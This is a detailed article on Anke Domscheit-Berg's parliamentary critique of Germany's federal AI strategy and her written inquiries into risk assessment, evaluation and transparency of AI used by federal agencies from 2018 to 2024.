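# Anke Domscheit-Berg's critique of the German federal government's AI strategy

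## The government's AI strategy and the member of parliament who questioned it

Anke Domscheit-Berg is a German publicist and politician who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 24 October 2017 to 25 March 2025. She handled internet policy for the Left (Die Linke), a socialist party that was in opposition throughout that time. Most of the federal government's early policy on artificial intelligence dates from her two terms. The cabinet adopted its AI strategy ("Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz") on 15 November 2018 and updated it on 2 December 2020, and the research ministry added an AI action plan in 2023. Domscheit-Berg criticised the government's course and put questions to the ministries.

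### Her work in the Bundestag

Domscheit-Berg came to parliament from consulting and the software industry, where she had seen public-sector IT from the supplier's side. According to her London Speaker Bureau profile, *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, she worked on IT projects at the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey and ran government relations for Microsoft in Germany from 2008 to 2011. She then founded opengov.me, a firm that advised politicians and authorities on open government, the practice of opening official data and decisions to the public.

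The Left put Domscheit-Berg on its Brandenburg list for the 2017 election although she was not a party member. She spoke for its parliamentary group for three and a half years before joining the party in April 2021. This is one more reason not to assume that every paper by the Left reflects her personal view.

Her main post was on the committee for digital affairs, which was called the "Ausschuss Digitale Agenda" in her first term and first met on 31 January 2018. The Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021), the official account of the committee's work, lists her as the Left's "Obfrau", the member who leads for a group in a committee. The Left had one other full member, Petra Sitte, whose name appears beside Domscheit-Berg's in much of the AI record. The committee held 74 of its 85 sessions up to 2021 behind closed doors, so the public record of Domscheit-Berg's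 own arguments consists mainly of plenary speeches, printed parliamentary papers and interviews.

The committee also had less to do with the AI strategy than one would expect from its name. The Bundestag made it the lead committee for four papers that term, but not for the AI strategy. It did lead on the digital implementation strategy ("Digitalisierung gestalten"), a separate government paper of November 2018 with 111 digital measures, AI among them. Parliament referred that paper to the committee in February 2019, and the committee formally took note of it on 19 May 2021.

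The OECD's directory of parliamentarians lists Domscheit-Berg as the Left's spokesperson for internet policy and a deputy member of the committees on transport and on education and research. She was also a deputy member of the AI study commission, a body of members of parliament and outside experts that reported in 2020. After the 2021 election she kept her place on the digital committee. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025), minutes of 29 January 2025, still lists her as the Left's full member, with Sitte now as deputy.

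Domscheit-Berg described her work in heise online's *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, an interview she gave to the computer magazine c't as she left parliament. She said that an opposition politician cannot point to a law she got passed. She saw herself as "the long arm of civil society" in the Bundestag, kept close contact with groups such as the Chaos Computer Club and Wikimedia, and invited experts from their circles to hearings. She said people inside the federal government had told her they respected the professional quality of her inquiries. She named funding for repair cafés and better reporting on the sustainability of federal IT as concrete results. She did not stand again in 2025 because she thought nobody should serve more than two terms.

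### The AI strategy of 2018

In a short paper of key points dated 18 July 2018, the federal government committed to finishing a full AI strategy by the end of November and presenting it at that year's Digital Summit in Nuremberg (Bundesregierung, 2018). The first aim was economic. The government wanted to make Germany the world's leading location for AI, above all by moving research results quickly into use and modernising public administration. It also wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a seal of quality known worldwide.

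The government then committed to using AI responsibly for the common good ("Gemeinwohl"), based on human dignity, privacy and equal treatment. It said it wanted to make AI systems open to checking and to prevent unlawful discrimination. It planned to fund research into how to control and trace algorithmic forecasts and decisions, as well as technology to protect privacy. It also wanted to use AI in security, for example to evaluate case data and find unknown patterns in them. It mentioned, almost in passing, that parts of the federal administration already used AI, naming the patent and trade mark office.

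On work, the Bundesregierung expected AI to change jobs in ways that earlier automation had not, and promised to put working people at the centre of development. The measures were these:

- a national strategy for further training, drawn up with employers and unions;
- observatories to follow the effects of AI on employment;
- money for companies to try out AI in the workplace;
- a review of co-determination, the legal say that German works councils have in company decisions, for cases where an employer introduces AI.

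The government worded its plans on co-determination cautiously, saying it would examine the existing rights and develop them further "where necessary". The key points included no total funding figure, and each ministry was to pay for its measures out of its existing budget plans.

The government consulted on the strategy between July and November. De.digital's official notice, *Federal government adopts artificial intelligence strategy* (2018), reports 109 comments from associations, organisations, institutions and businesses in an online consultation, and six specialist forums with experts. When members of parliament asked about the strategy while it was still being drafted, the government said it was based on the July key points and repeated the November deadline.

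The economy, research and labour ministries put the strategy before the cabinet. Economy minister Peter Altmaier named the research and labour ministers as his partners in the letter that sent the strategy to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 15 November (Bundesregierung, 2018). The strategy had three main aims: to make Germany and Europe a leading AI location, to develop and use AI responsibly and for the common good, and to embed it in society through public dialogue and active policy.

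Research minister Karliczek (2019), in *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung*, told the Bundestag on 15 February 2019 that the government would invest 3 billion euros by 2025, money that was new compared with July. She presented the strategy as four pillars. The first was helping businesses use AI, especially the mid-sized firms of the "Mittelstand". The second was talent, with 100 new AI professorships. The third was a network of research centres, built on the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and four newer centres in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen. The fourth was a set of values that she defined against both China and the United States, rejecting total state control as well as the American way. She ended by comparing the strategy to AI systems, saying that both learn.

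iwd's *Künstliche Intelligenz wie Deutschland vorankommen will*, an article from the information service of the German Economic Institute, adds that the network was to have at least twelve centres and that the figure for professorships was a minimum. The chairs came with a legal complication. German universities are the business of the states, and in July the government had promised new chairs only within the limits of the constitution.

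Sources differ on how much of the 3 billion euros would be spent in the first year. iwd put the provision in the 2019 budget at around 500 million euros. Members of the Green group, in a written inquiry printed by the Bundestag, asked what the government would do with the 50 million euros planned for 2019. The two figures probably cover different periods, since the strategy promised 500 million euros for 2019 and the following years together, and 2019 itself could be a small part of that.

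### What the 2020 update added

The December 2020 update kept the strategy's framework but raised planned federal spending on AI up to 2025 from 3 billion to 5 billion euros (Bundesregierung, 2020). The additional 2 billion came from the stimulus package that the governing coalition agreed in June 2020 in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. It was meant chiefly for modernised computing infrastructure and new supercomputers. It was also meant to fund access to previously inaccessible data, long-term support for the research centres, "application hubs" to link those centres with companies in their regions, and "AI ecosystems" with international appeal. The government had not yet divided up the money and said it was still preparing an overall plan. Any spending beyond the 5 billion would have to be fully and permanently offset.

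Three themes gained prominence: fighting pandemics, sustainability (above all the environment and climate), and European and international networking. The measures fell under five headings: skilled people, research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. Seven expert forums had contributed, and the federal government wrote that it had taken up ideas from the AI study commission in every field.

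The update also took stock of AI in Germany. Only about six percent of the companies in a government-commissioned survey used AI. Of those companies, 30 percent had AI jobs to fill in 2019, and 43 percent of those jobs stayed empty. Germany ranked fifth in the world by number of scientific publications on AI, but according to one talent report, more AI researchers with doctorates were leaving the country than arriving.

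The federal government reaffirmed its goal of supporting 100 new professorships and said the funding would run over several years. It cited the new Alexander von Humboldt professorships for AI, meant for researchers of international standing, as an example. It also planned to link the six existing centres with the new application hubs in a network of at least twelve centres and hubs.

The update mentioned the common good again and this time included a role for civil society. The government wanted responsible AI oriented towards the common good to become the trademark of an "AI Made in Europe", and it undertook to help civil-society groups form networks and take part in developing and using such AI. For the world of work, it relied on an AI observatory, which was to publish its first indicators in 2021. The section on skills had one short sentence on public administration, stating that authorities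 would also build up AI expertise.

### Rules by level of risk

Both government papers left open how far AI needed its own laws. By 2020, one answer already proposed was a risk-class model, which sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and attaches stricter duties to the riskier ones. The same technique can fall into different classes depending on its use. A program that sorts holiday photos needs no special rules, whereas one that helps decide who receives a welfare benefit may have to meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, a panel of experts advising the federal government, proposed a model with five levels, ranging from no special requirements for systems with little or no potential for harm to a full or partial ban. The effect of any such model depends heavily on who assigns the classes and on what grounds.

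The European Union built its AI Act on the same idea. The European Commission set out options in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the regulation in April 2021. The act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It classifies AI as high-risk in certain sensitive areas, including recruitment, access to public benefits, policing and migration, and imposes duties on providers and on the organisations that use these systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be recognisable as AI, and most applications carry few or no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind many products. As an EU regulation, the act applies directly to companies and public authorities in Germany.

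### How a written inquiry works

In her parting interview, Domscheit-Berg singled out one tool, the written inquiry ("Kleine Anfrage"), a list of questions that the government must answer in writing. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, only a parliamentary group or at least five percent of all members can submit one. The president of the Bundestag passes the questions on to the government, which has fourteen days to reply unless the two sides agree to extend the deadline. One ministry collects material from the others and answers for the whole government. The Bundestag then publishes the reply together with the questions, as it did on 5 February 2019, when the Bundesregierung (2019) answered a Green inquiry about the priorities of the AI strategy.

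The heading of an inquiry typically lists a few names, followed by "further members" and the name of the group. The rules give the first name no special legal weight, but by custom it belongs to the member who took charge of the inquiry. The order of the names often shows this. The Bundesregierung's reply to an inquiry from the Left about lobbyists' influence on the AI strategy lists Petra Sitte, Doris Achelwilm and Simone Barrientos at the top. The names after Sitte's are in alphabetical order, so the inquiry was hers, though the whole group stood behind it. A colleague's name further down the list is evidence of support, not authorship. Being listed first does not prove that a member wrote every question either, since staff and colleagues contribute.

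The Left's parliamentary group dissolved in December 2023, late in Domscheit-Berg's time in parliament, after a split in the party. In February 2024 the remaining members gained recognition as a "Gruppe", a smaller unit with fewer rights, and could again table written inquiries, now under the new name.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that the constitution gives parliament the right to question the government and obliges the government to answer. In November 2017, two weeks after Domscheit-Berg took her seat, the court ruled that the government had wrongly withheld information about the railway company Deutsche Bahn and about bank supervision. The government must answer questions on matters within its own responsibility, which does not include the work of the states and their police forces. It must make a reasonable effort to find the information, including in the agencies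 under its ministries.

The government may withhold details of decisions it is still deliberating on, information whose release would endanger the security or welfare of the state, and facts protected by the basic rights of third parties, such as a company's trade secrets. It can also decline to answer when the research would take unreasonable effort. In each case it must give parliament a reason, and simply citing secrecy is not enough. Instead of withholding part of a reply, the government can classify it and deposit it in the Bundestag's secure document office, where members may read it but may not make the contents public.

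## 2018 to 2021: objections to the strategy and its update

### The inquiry of October 2018

Six weeks before the cabinet adopted the AI strategy, Domscheit-Berg was one of thirteen co-signatories of a written inquiry, led by Petra Sitte, into how the ministries were drafting it. *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (Sitte, Achelwilm and colleagues, 2018) contains 29 questions, many of them about which ministries, advisory councils and private firms were involved in the drafting.

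They asked how the government defined AI and whether the definition limited what it could fund, but not what the strategy would cost in total. The Bundesregierung (2018) replied that it meant "weak" AI, systems that solve particular practical problems and can improve themselves, and that this definition did not limit funding. The answer was convenient because, with such a loose definition, the ministries could later count many kinds of project towards their AI spending.

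On participation, the government pointed to its online consultation and six expert forums. It had studied other countries' AI strategies but had not coordinated the drafting with any of those countries, and the EU's expert group on AI had played no part. Sitte and her colleagues also asked how many people from the management consultancy Roland Berger were working on the strategy, and at what cost. The government referred them to an earlier answer, said it had hired no other private contractor, and left open whether consultants would help carry out or evaluate the strategy.

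The question about work concerned a new think tank in the labour ministry, the "Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft". The government said the think tank would study how companies use AI and look for examples that put people at the centre. The government did not discuss jobs or workers' rights.

The government's answers on the common good were little better. It said it had a duty to promote AI that serves the common good. But when the signatories asked whether it would change the law so that authorities also had to publish data collected for research, it only pointed to a review of the law that it was already required to submit to parliament.

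Some of the plainest answers were about security. The defence ministry had no separate AI strategy. ZITiS, the agency that builds forensic and surveillance tools for the security authorities, planned its first AI projects for 2019.

When asked how the AI strategy related to the digital implementation strategy, the government replied briefly that the first was a component of the second. This reply matters more than the others for following Domscheit-Berg's own criticism, because she attacked the digital implementation strategy in the plenary three months later.

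### Two debates in February 2019

The Bundestag debated the AI strategy on 15 February 2019 and the digital implementation strategy six days later. Domscheit-Berg spoke only in the second debate. Sitte and Jessica Tatti spoke for the Left in the first, according to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/81* (2019). In that first debate, Daniela Kluckert of the FDP, a pro-business liberal party, asked why Germany accepts 3,300 road deaths a year when self-driving cars could make traffic much safer. Domscheit-Berg was the only member outside the FDP whom the stenographers recorded as clapping. This is minor evidence that she did not oppose the technology.

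Sitte complained that the AI strategy began by promising technology that serves people but then dealt only with competition and Germany's standing as a business location. She wanted a public discussion of what AI was for, how to prevent discrimination and how to limit monopoly power, and she wanted the government to clearly reject AI-based weapons. She said it had merely compiled a catalogue of the ministries' measures.

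Tatti addressed the chapter on work. She said the further training strategy was already in the digital implementation strategy, and the promises on co-determination and employee data protection were not new either. She also said the planned AI observatory would only watch while companies such as Amazon monitored their staff. René Röspel of the Social Democrats (SPD), one of the governing parties, interjected that this was technology assessment and entirely the right approach. Two of Domscheit-Berg's colleagues made these objections, which represent her party's case against the AI strategy.

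Her own speech followed on 21 February and appears in full in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/83* (2019). She argued that the government's first task in a digital revolution was to decide where the country should be heading and to derive a plan from that. She said it had produced "not even the simulation of a common strategy" but a loose-leaf collection of 150 pages. None of the measures, she said, came with the minimum information: when it starts, when it ends, what it costs and what it should achieve.

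Her main example was a measure from health minister Jens Spahn to promote digital skills in the health professions. It had two steps: prioritising possible measures, then implementing measures. She contrasted this with a study Spahn wanted on the psychological effects of abortion, for which he knew exactly what he would spend: 5 million euros over three years.

She inferred the lack of coordination from the measures. Two ministries had each described a project to teach digital skills to older people in the countryside, apparently without considering a joint one. Only the environment ministry planned ways for citizens to take part online. The introduction to the chapter on the modern state mentioned open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, but she asked why the only measure that would promote it was in Africa.

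In the passage on the common good, Domscheit-Berg said she could find no funding programme for young companies with a social purpose. Half of all social enterprises, she said, called state funding the hardest kind of finance to get, and a third of social start-ups had no income of their own. She argued that venture capital would not fill the gap, because investors look for profit and these companies do not exist to make it. If digitalisation was supposed to serve people, she said, the state had to give social start-ups a chance.

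She spent most of her four or five minutes on broadband, mobile coverage and the paper's failings, and said less about jobs. Near the end she accused the government of lacking the courage to ask how the welfare system would have to change to keep working "when we share our jobs with robots", but she offered no answer of her own.

### Was she talking about AI?

Domscheit-Berg spoke about the robots but did not mention AI or the AI strategy, although both coalition speakers before her had done so. Dorothee Bär, the minister of state for digital affairs in the Chancellery, praised the 3 billion euros and the 100 new professorships. Sören Bartol of the SPD spent so much of his speech on AI that Dieter Janecek of the Greens told him the speech would have suited the previous week's debate.

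Her criticism applies to the AI strategy only indirectly. The government sent both papers to parliament on the same day, and the Bundesregierung's *Digitalisierung gestalten* (2018) has a long chapter on innovation, the field the AI pledge belonged to. But the AI strategy was one of the better-specified items under that heading. It had a sum of money, an end date and two countable targets, the chairs and at least twelve research centres. The charge that nobody had stated costs or results fits it less well than it fits Spahn's two steps.

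The FDP raised an objection that fits the AI strategy more closely. Mario Brandenburg told the Bundestag on 15 February that his group had asked the government for indicators of success. The government had replied that these were not appropriate for a holistic strategy like its own. Brandenburg pointed out that France had included indicators in its strategy, and asked how anyone would know whether the German one had worked. This applies Domscheit-Berg's objection about the missing "result" to AI, and it is stronger than her version because the government had refused on principle to provide indicators.

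### The coalition's reply

Nadine Schön of the Christian Democrats (CDU) gave the fullest defence on 21 February. She said the government had for the first time set out all its digital measures in one place, sorted by field of action rather than by ministry, with goals, timetables and steps. She said it had also set priorities, with the programme to equip schools coming first under digital education, and that the federal and state governments had just agreed on that programme.

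In her speech, Schön conceded that some measures lacked concrete steps, citing the labour ministry's plan to try out flexible working hours. She wanted the strategy to look beyond 2021 and to have funding, since the finance minister, facing a gap of 25 billion euros, had first proposed cutting a digital fund. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's own newspaper, summarises both sides in *Der digitale Ruck*, the lead report in its special on digitalisation. Its debate supplement prints the speeches, with Domscheit-Berg's on page three.

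Bartol's defence was more general. He admitted that Germany was late on AI but said it was now acting all the more consistently. He called the 3 billion euros well invested, citing studies that projected AI would raise Germany's economic output by 11 percent by 2030.

Domscheit-Berg overstated her case if she meant that none of the 111 measures had dates. Das Parlament noted timetables for some of them, and so did a later written inquiry, *Stand der Umsetzung der Umsetzungsstrategie der Bundesregierung Digitalisierung gestalten*, archived on the site kleineAnfragen. The inquiry quoted a plan for the cultural sector with one phase in 2018 and 2019 and another in 2020. Domscheit-Berg had herself praised the development ministry for being specific. She was right about costs. The same inquiry stated that the government had named neither the resources for reaching its goals nor an order of priority.

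The government disagreed about priorities, saying in a reply that the Bundestag printed under a nearly identical title that each chapter of the strategy began with them. By then it had revised the paper. The version that went to the cabinet's digital committee on 9 October 2019 gave the current state of each measure. This addresses part of her complaint, but the reply doesn't link the revision to her or to anyone else in the opposition.

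The rest of the opposition also saw the paper as a jumble but drew other conclusions. Frank Sitta of the FDP thanked the government for a useful inventory, but said it was not a strategy and asked for a digital ministry. Janecek wanted priorities and budgets, and a week earlier he had asked for AI that lowers energy and resource use. He shared Domscheit-Berg's concern for the common good and proposed a foundation for social innovation on Swedish and British lines. Das Parlament conceded in an editorial that the paper was a jumble, but defended its breadth because digitalisation touches every area of life.

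### The 2020 update and the AI study commission

By the time parliament debated the 2020 update, the government had two sets of expert advice. The Data Ethics Commission had reported in 2019 and the AI study commission in autumn 2020, shortly before the update. Janecek, who sat on the study commission, was already worried about the timing in 2019, when he told Das Parlament that a government naturally acts faster than a parliament and that the two had to take care not to drift apart.

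In the debate on 16 April 2021, Sitte again spoke for the Left (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht, 222. Sitzung*, 2021). Her speech is evidence of the party's position, not of Domscheit-Berg's. Her main objections were that the common good got no more than a heading, though the Left had asked for more orientation towards it, and that the update contained no concrete proposals for regulation. The first did not surprise her much, but the second did, and she called it a capital error.

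The study commission had supplied such proposals. Sitte listed three from its project group on media, in which she had worked:

- transparency about the algorithms that online platforms use;
- recommendations on microtargeting, the practice of sending personalised messages to very small groups;
- access to platform data for researchers.

She argued that the government could have accepted or rejected them but had done neither. She also argued that the time to put forward ideas was while European rules were under discussion, anticipating the defence that the government was waiting for those rules.

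Her last point was about trust. The update referred to trustworthy AI, yet Palantir, an American company that processes large amounts of data for intelligence services, regularly took part in discussions on GAIA-X, the project for a trustworthy European data infrastructure.

Röspel, for the SPD, gave a different account of the study commission's work. He said its members had spent a long time on how far AI should serve the common good, and that the government had taken up their proposal that it should. It had also accepted their demand to involve civil society. The update supports his account, since it includes a commitment to help civil-society groups take part in developing AI. Sitte's word "heading" was a little unfair. But Röspel was talking about aims, and he named no recommendation on regulation that the government had adopted.

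Sitte received some support on that point from within the coalition. A draft of the EU's AI regulation had become public that week, and Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD found it toothless in parts and dangerous in others. In many high-risk cases, including software that checks creditworthiness, a manufacturer's own declaration would be enough. Like Sitte, she pointed to existing recommendations. She recommended the separate opinions that her group had attached to the study commission's report, and asked for a risk-based approach like the one the Data Ethics Commission had proposed. The binding rules did eventually come from Brussels, which makes the government's reticence in 2020 easier to understand but does not answer Sitte's objection that nobody could tell from the update what Germany would argue for there.

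The debate ended with a vote on which committee should lead on the update. The AfD, a far-right party, had proposed the digital affairs committee, on which Domscheit-Berg sat, and the Left and the Greens voted with it. The coalition and the FDP outvoted them and sent the update to the research committee.

### What the government spent

Domscheit-Berg's complaint about delivery is easiest to test against spending, and the best figures on that come from the Greens. Their member Anna Christmann told the Bundestag in February 2019 that the government had not yet worked out how to distribute the 50 million euros budgeted for that year. Andreas Steier of the CDU cited the same sum in that debate as proof of progress.

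Two years later, Christmann told the Bundestag that the government had spent 137 million euros on the strategy in 2020, when it needed to spend 500 million a year. At the 2020 rate, she said, it would take 35 years to reach the 5 billion euros set out in the update, and she declared the strategy as good as failed. She added that the only funding for joint European projects had been a call with France, worth 5 million euros, which had drawn 150 applications.

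Her yardstick of 500 million euros a year was lenient. If the government had spent all of the 50 million in 2019 and the 137 million in 2020, another five years at 500 million would have brought the total to about 2.7 billion euros by the end of 2025, close to the original pledge but little more than half of the new one. To reach 5 billion, it would have needed to spend more than 950 million a year from 2021 on, about seven times the 2020 amount.

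There are reasons to doubt Christmann's verdict of "failed". Research programmes usually spend slowly at first, because ministries have to write calls for proposals and universities have to appoint people before much money is paid out. She gave no breakdown of the 137 million, and the government's loose definition of AI makes any such total hard to determine. Bär had also promised that contributions from industry and the states would immediately double the 3 billion to 6 billion, though she presented this as a calculation, not as money received.

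Joana Cotar of the AfD raised a similar doubt about the professorships in 2019. She asked how universities on German pay scales would attract top researchers whom other countries were also trying to recruit, and found no answer in the strategy. The 100 professorships were still a goal in the December 2020 update.

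## 2022 to 2024: her inquiries into the government's own use of AI

In her second term, Domscheit-Berg turned from the government's plans for AI to the AI that ministries and agencies were already using. The government answered four written inquiries about this between January 2022 and July 2024. Each lists her name first and Sitte's second, which by custom makes the inquiries hers, though the opinions in them are those of all the signatories.

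### Two answers in 2022

In the first inquiry, the signatories complained that the 2020 update had left out the AI study commission's and the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations for the public sector. They asked which federal bodies used AI or automated decisions, for what purpose, on what data and from which supplier. They also asked whether anyone had applied a risk-class model before choosing a system, and whether anyone had ever decided against a system as a result.

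The federal government replied in a paper dated 14 January 2022 that listed at least 86 numbered uses. In "the overwhelming majority" of cases, it said, nobody had used a risk-class model. It named eight exceptions, but some of those were not risk-class models. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, had reported two "risk classes" called "freshly infected" and "infection more than six months ago". These are a program's findings about an infection, not ratings of the harm the program itself could cause. Only one entry followed the scheme in the European Commission's draft AI regulation. The government mentioned no case in which a risk assessment had stopped a system.

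In a sharper follow-up on 7 July, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2022) called the government's answers on risk incomplete and off the subject. They asked the government to explain why the officials who wrote those answers evidently did not know what a risk-class model was. They also asked for the first time how staff had been trained to choose and use the systems, and who had evaluated them.

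The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2022) answered on 5 August that it knew what a risk-class model was. It said there were almost no such models because the federal authorities were in a test phase, exploring what AI could do for them. It added that most systems were not fully automated, that AI was often only one component of a longer analysis, and that the uses were too diverse for a single model. It said it took the expert bodies' recommendations into account.

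The test-phase defence has some merit. Customs officers tried out image recognition for spotting counterfeit goods, found the trial version unsuitable for real work and went no further, which is how a test phase should work. But a risk-class model is most useful before the public starts using a system, and six chatbots were already answering citizens' questions about subjects such as vehicle tax, COVID-19 and giving up smoking. The government called them pilots and said it would evaluate them when the pilot ended.

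When asked about training and evaluation, the government referred to tables, part of which it classified. It was also considering creating an advice and evaluation centre for AI in the civil administration and an office to assess algorithms used by the security authorities. Domscheit-Berg had already asked about both bodies in a written question of her own.

### 119 uses in 2023

In *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, dated 18 April 2023, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues repeated their questions on risk, training and evaluation and added others on energy use, generative AI and spending under the AI strategy. On 17 May the Bundesregierung listed 95 uses but refused to say anything about the AI systems of the federal police forces and intelligence services. On 26 September the Bundesregierung (2023) published a supplement with 24 police uses, 16 at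 the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and eight at the Federal Police, which brought the total to 119.

The agencies had to enter a risk class for each use, following the draft of the AI Act. Counted up, their entries look like this:

| Risk class entered | May 2023 | September 2023 (police) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or minimal risk | 45 | 7 | 52 |
| No model applied | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Another model or assessment | 8 | 0 | 8 |
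| High risk | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No information | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| All uses | 95 | 24 | 119 |

About half of the uses now had a risk class from the draft act, which was progress compared with January 2022. The classes themselves are less reassuring, since the BKA rated its face recognition system as low or minimal risk, while the two uses labelled high-risk were Federal Police security equipment and the BKA's research into the uses and misuses of the image generator Midjourney.

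According to the BKA, an investigator uploads a picture of an unknown suspect or victim to that system, which returns a list of people sorted by similarity. Trained experts then check the candidates under a two-person rule. The BKA acquired the system from Cognitec in 2008 and could not say how the manufacturer had trained it, because that was a trade secret. Under "evaluation", the BKA answered yes, explaining that experts verify every result. It conceded that it could test the system's general performance only to a very limited extent because it lacked suitable data, and it published no evaluation results.

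Checking every candidate guards against acting on a false match. But it cannot show whom the system misses, or whether the system discriminates by making more mistakes with some groups than with others, a risk Domscheit-Berg kept raising. The AI Act as adopted classifies remote biometric identification as high-risk, so the BKA's label would be hard to defend today.

Some of the most sensitive entries have no risk class. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees was preparing a program that marks passages in the transcripts of asylum hearings if they might matter to the security authorities. A caseworker then decides whether to report them. The office had applied no risk model, though it planned intensive training before the general rollout and regular evaluation afterward. When the signatories asked in 2022 how often the program's hints had led to a report, the government said it kept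 no separate statistics. The Federal Police had five tools for searching seized phones and computers. Most of these tools sort pictures into categories such as drugs and weapons. The Federal Police listed no risk model or evaluation for any of the five, and the suppliers trained the users.

Across the police supplement, the two forces reported an evaluation for nine uses and none for 13, and withheld the information for the other two. The Federal Police gave a circular reason for not evaluating a program that looks for cyberattacks in log data, saying it had rated the risk as low. It did check the results while training the model.

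The answers on staff training varied just as much. BKA photo experts take a course lasting several months, and those who qualify as expert witnesses train for three years. The Federal Institute of Hydrology reported no user training for any of its 11 uses, though training matters less for a task like telling fish from other objects in underwater videos.

According to the May reply, the government had so far provided 3.5 billion euros in additional money for the AI strategy. It had spent 1.28 billion of this and committed another 1.5 billion for 2023 to 2025. Spending had picked up since the 137 million that Christmann reported for 2020, but the 3.5 billion was still well short of the 5 billion announced in the update.

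### The argument of June 2024

Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues made their case most fully in the preamble to the last inquiry, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, of 5 June 2024. They reused the title and much of the text of the previous year's inquiry. They welcomed the AI Act, which the European Parliament had passed that March, as urgently needed, but expected it to leave unregulated every system already running when it took effect. They argued that the state therefore had to look for unwanted consequences itself, without waiting for the law.

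They also said that the state in particular had to be careful, because people often depend on public authorities and cannot go elsewhere, so the side effects of a bad system can be severe. They added that software is not neutral, since the people who build it have interests and the training data often contain social prejudice.

The signatories noted that more than 100 AI applications were already in use within the government's remit, a cautious figure given the 119 entries of 2023. Parliament's own AI study commission, the Data Ethics Commission and the Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network funded by the research ministry, had all recommended risk-class models or similar assessments, but the authorities had not applied them. This gave the signatories the "overall impression" that the government was using AI without systematically weighing risks, protecting against discrimination or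 evaluating the results, and so without the necessary care. They cited the Netherlands, which had had a national AI register since 2022, as an example of a different approach.

The preamble does not quote the AI strategy, but its charge raises doubt about whether the government was keeping its 2018 promise of responsible AI, since the government could not say which of its own systems were risky.

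The argument's legal premise was too strong. The act as adopted exempts many older high-risk systems unless someone changes them significantly, but public authorities have until August 2030 to bring theirs into line, so their exemption is not permanent. The claim that the authorities had not applied the recommendations also needs qualifying. The labour ministry had used the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid, along with a data protection assessment and the draft AI Act, to classify a digital assistant that searches its documents. It published the resulting class, low or minimal risk, in an agreement with its staff. This was a rare exception among the 119 entries, but it shows that an ordinary ministry could do what the signatories were asking for.

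The weaker step in the argument is the inference from missing risk models to missing care. Many of the uses are plainly harmless, such as groundwater forecasts and maps of radon in the soil, and any sensible risk model would put them in the lowest class and require no further steps. Specialists may handle them with great care without ever filling in a risk form. But risk classification is what separates these uses from the asylum transcripts, and in 2023 both could carry the same entry, "not applied". The argument is convincing as a complaint about missing safeguards, but it does not establish that any particular system had harmed anyone, and the signatories did not claim that it had.

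### Energy, pay and copyright

The series had covered energy since 2023. The signatories thought the public debate, including the government's contributions, paid too little attention to the electricity needed to train and run AI models. They proposed requiring manufacturers to disclose energy use and greenhouse gas emissions for both stages, and requiring authorities to consider these figures when buying a system. In 2024 they extended the demand to research funding, where they wanted such figures to become a criterion that is checked in practice.

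The 2023 tables support the complaint. Most agencies had recorded no sustainability criteria or said that none were compulsory. The patent office could not separate the energy its AI used from that of other programs on the same hardware, and the federal tax office had monthly figures only for whole data centres. But the labour ministry had included energy efficiency in a Europe-wide tender for its search assistant and considered it when comparing bids, so the demand was workable for procurement. Disclosure about training is harder because it depends on manufacturers, many of them abroad.

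In 2024 the signatories raised two new issues. They asked whether the people who train the systems received locally adequate wages and proper protection at work, and how the government checked this when choosing a product. They also asked how far developers had used copyrighted material for training, and how the government ensured this was lawful. Both issues concern the supply chain, about which a ministry buying a finished product may know very little. In 2023, agencies had already said they did not know what data their airport scanners and face recognition were based on. In the main text of its reply, the government took no general position on pay or copyright and referred the signatories to the annex.

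### What the government answered in 2024

The federal government replied on 4 July (Bundesregierung, 2024). The new annex added a column stating what problem each system was meant to solve. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues had explicitly asked for this, complaining that the government had skipped the question in 2023.

Two entries from the labour ministry show what the column added. One listed the search assistant again, now called CAI, which was meant to help staff find documents faster and prepare decisions. The other was a prototype that used ChatGPT to give officials an overview of the demands and reasons in associations' comments on draft laws. The ministry ran it on a contractor's server and restricted it to comments already published online. Neither system made decisions automatically, but a useful evaluation of the prototype would also have to cover, for instance, whether the overview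 drops or distorts some associations' demands before an official sees them.

The signatories had asked when a model for classifying AI systems by risk would be ready and whether authorities would have to use it before introducing new systems. The government answered neither question. It praised the potential of AI, referred to its 2023 answer and said it was still examining what the AI Act's risk classes meant for the administration. The 2022 test phase had produced voluntary guidelines for the labour and social administration, but no model for the federal authorities as a whole.

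The planned institutions had also moved slowly. The interior ministry was still setting up the advice centre, whose name no longer included the word "evaluation". The office for assessing the security authorities' algorithms was still unfinished. A competence centre for AI at the Bundesdruckerei, the federally owned printing and security company, had been operating since June 2023.

The signatories had offered three possible answers on an AI register: one for all levels of government, one for federal bodies only, or none, with reasons. The government chose none of these. It was developing a "marketplace of AI possibilities" to match authorities with suitable applications, and said it was taking a transparency register into account in that work. A marketplace mainly helps officials reuse software. It will not automatically let the public see what the state uses, which the Dutch register that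 Domscheit-Berg held up as a model is meant to do.

### Secrecy and the limits of the definition

One of the government's two arguments throughout the inquiries was that nobody can cleanly separate AI from ordinary software. It therefore listed only cases in which an authority used AI deliberately and explicitly to automate decisions or recognise patterns. In 2022 it gave firewalls as an example of what this excluded. By 2024 it had added word processing and other office software, and it also left out plans at a very early stage. It admitted in August 2022 that it kept no overview of the AI-based tools its staff used in their daily work.

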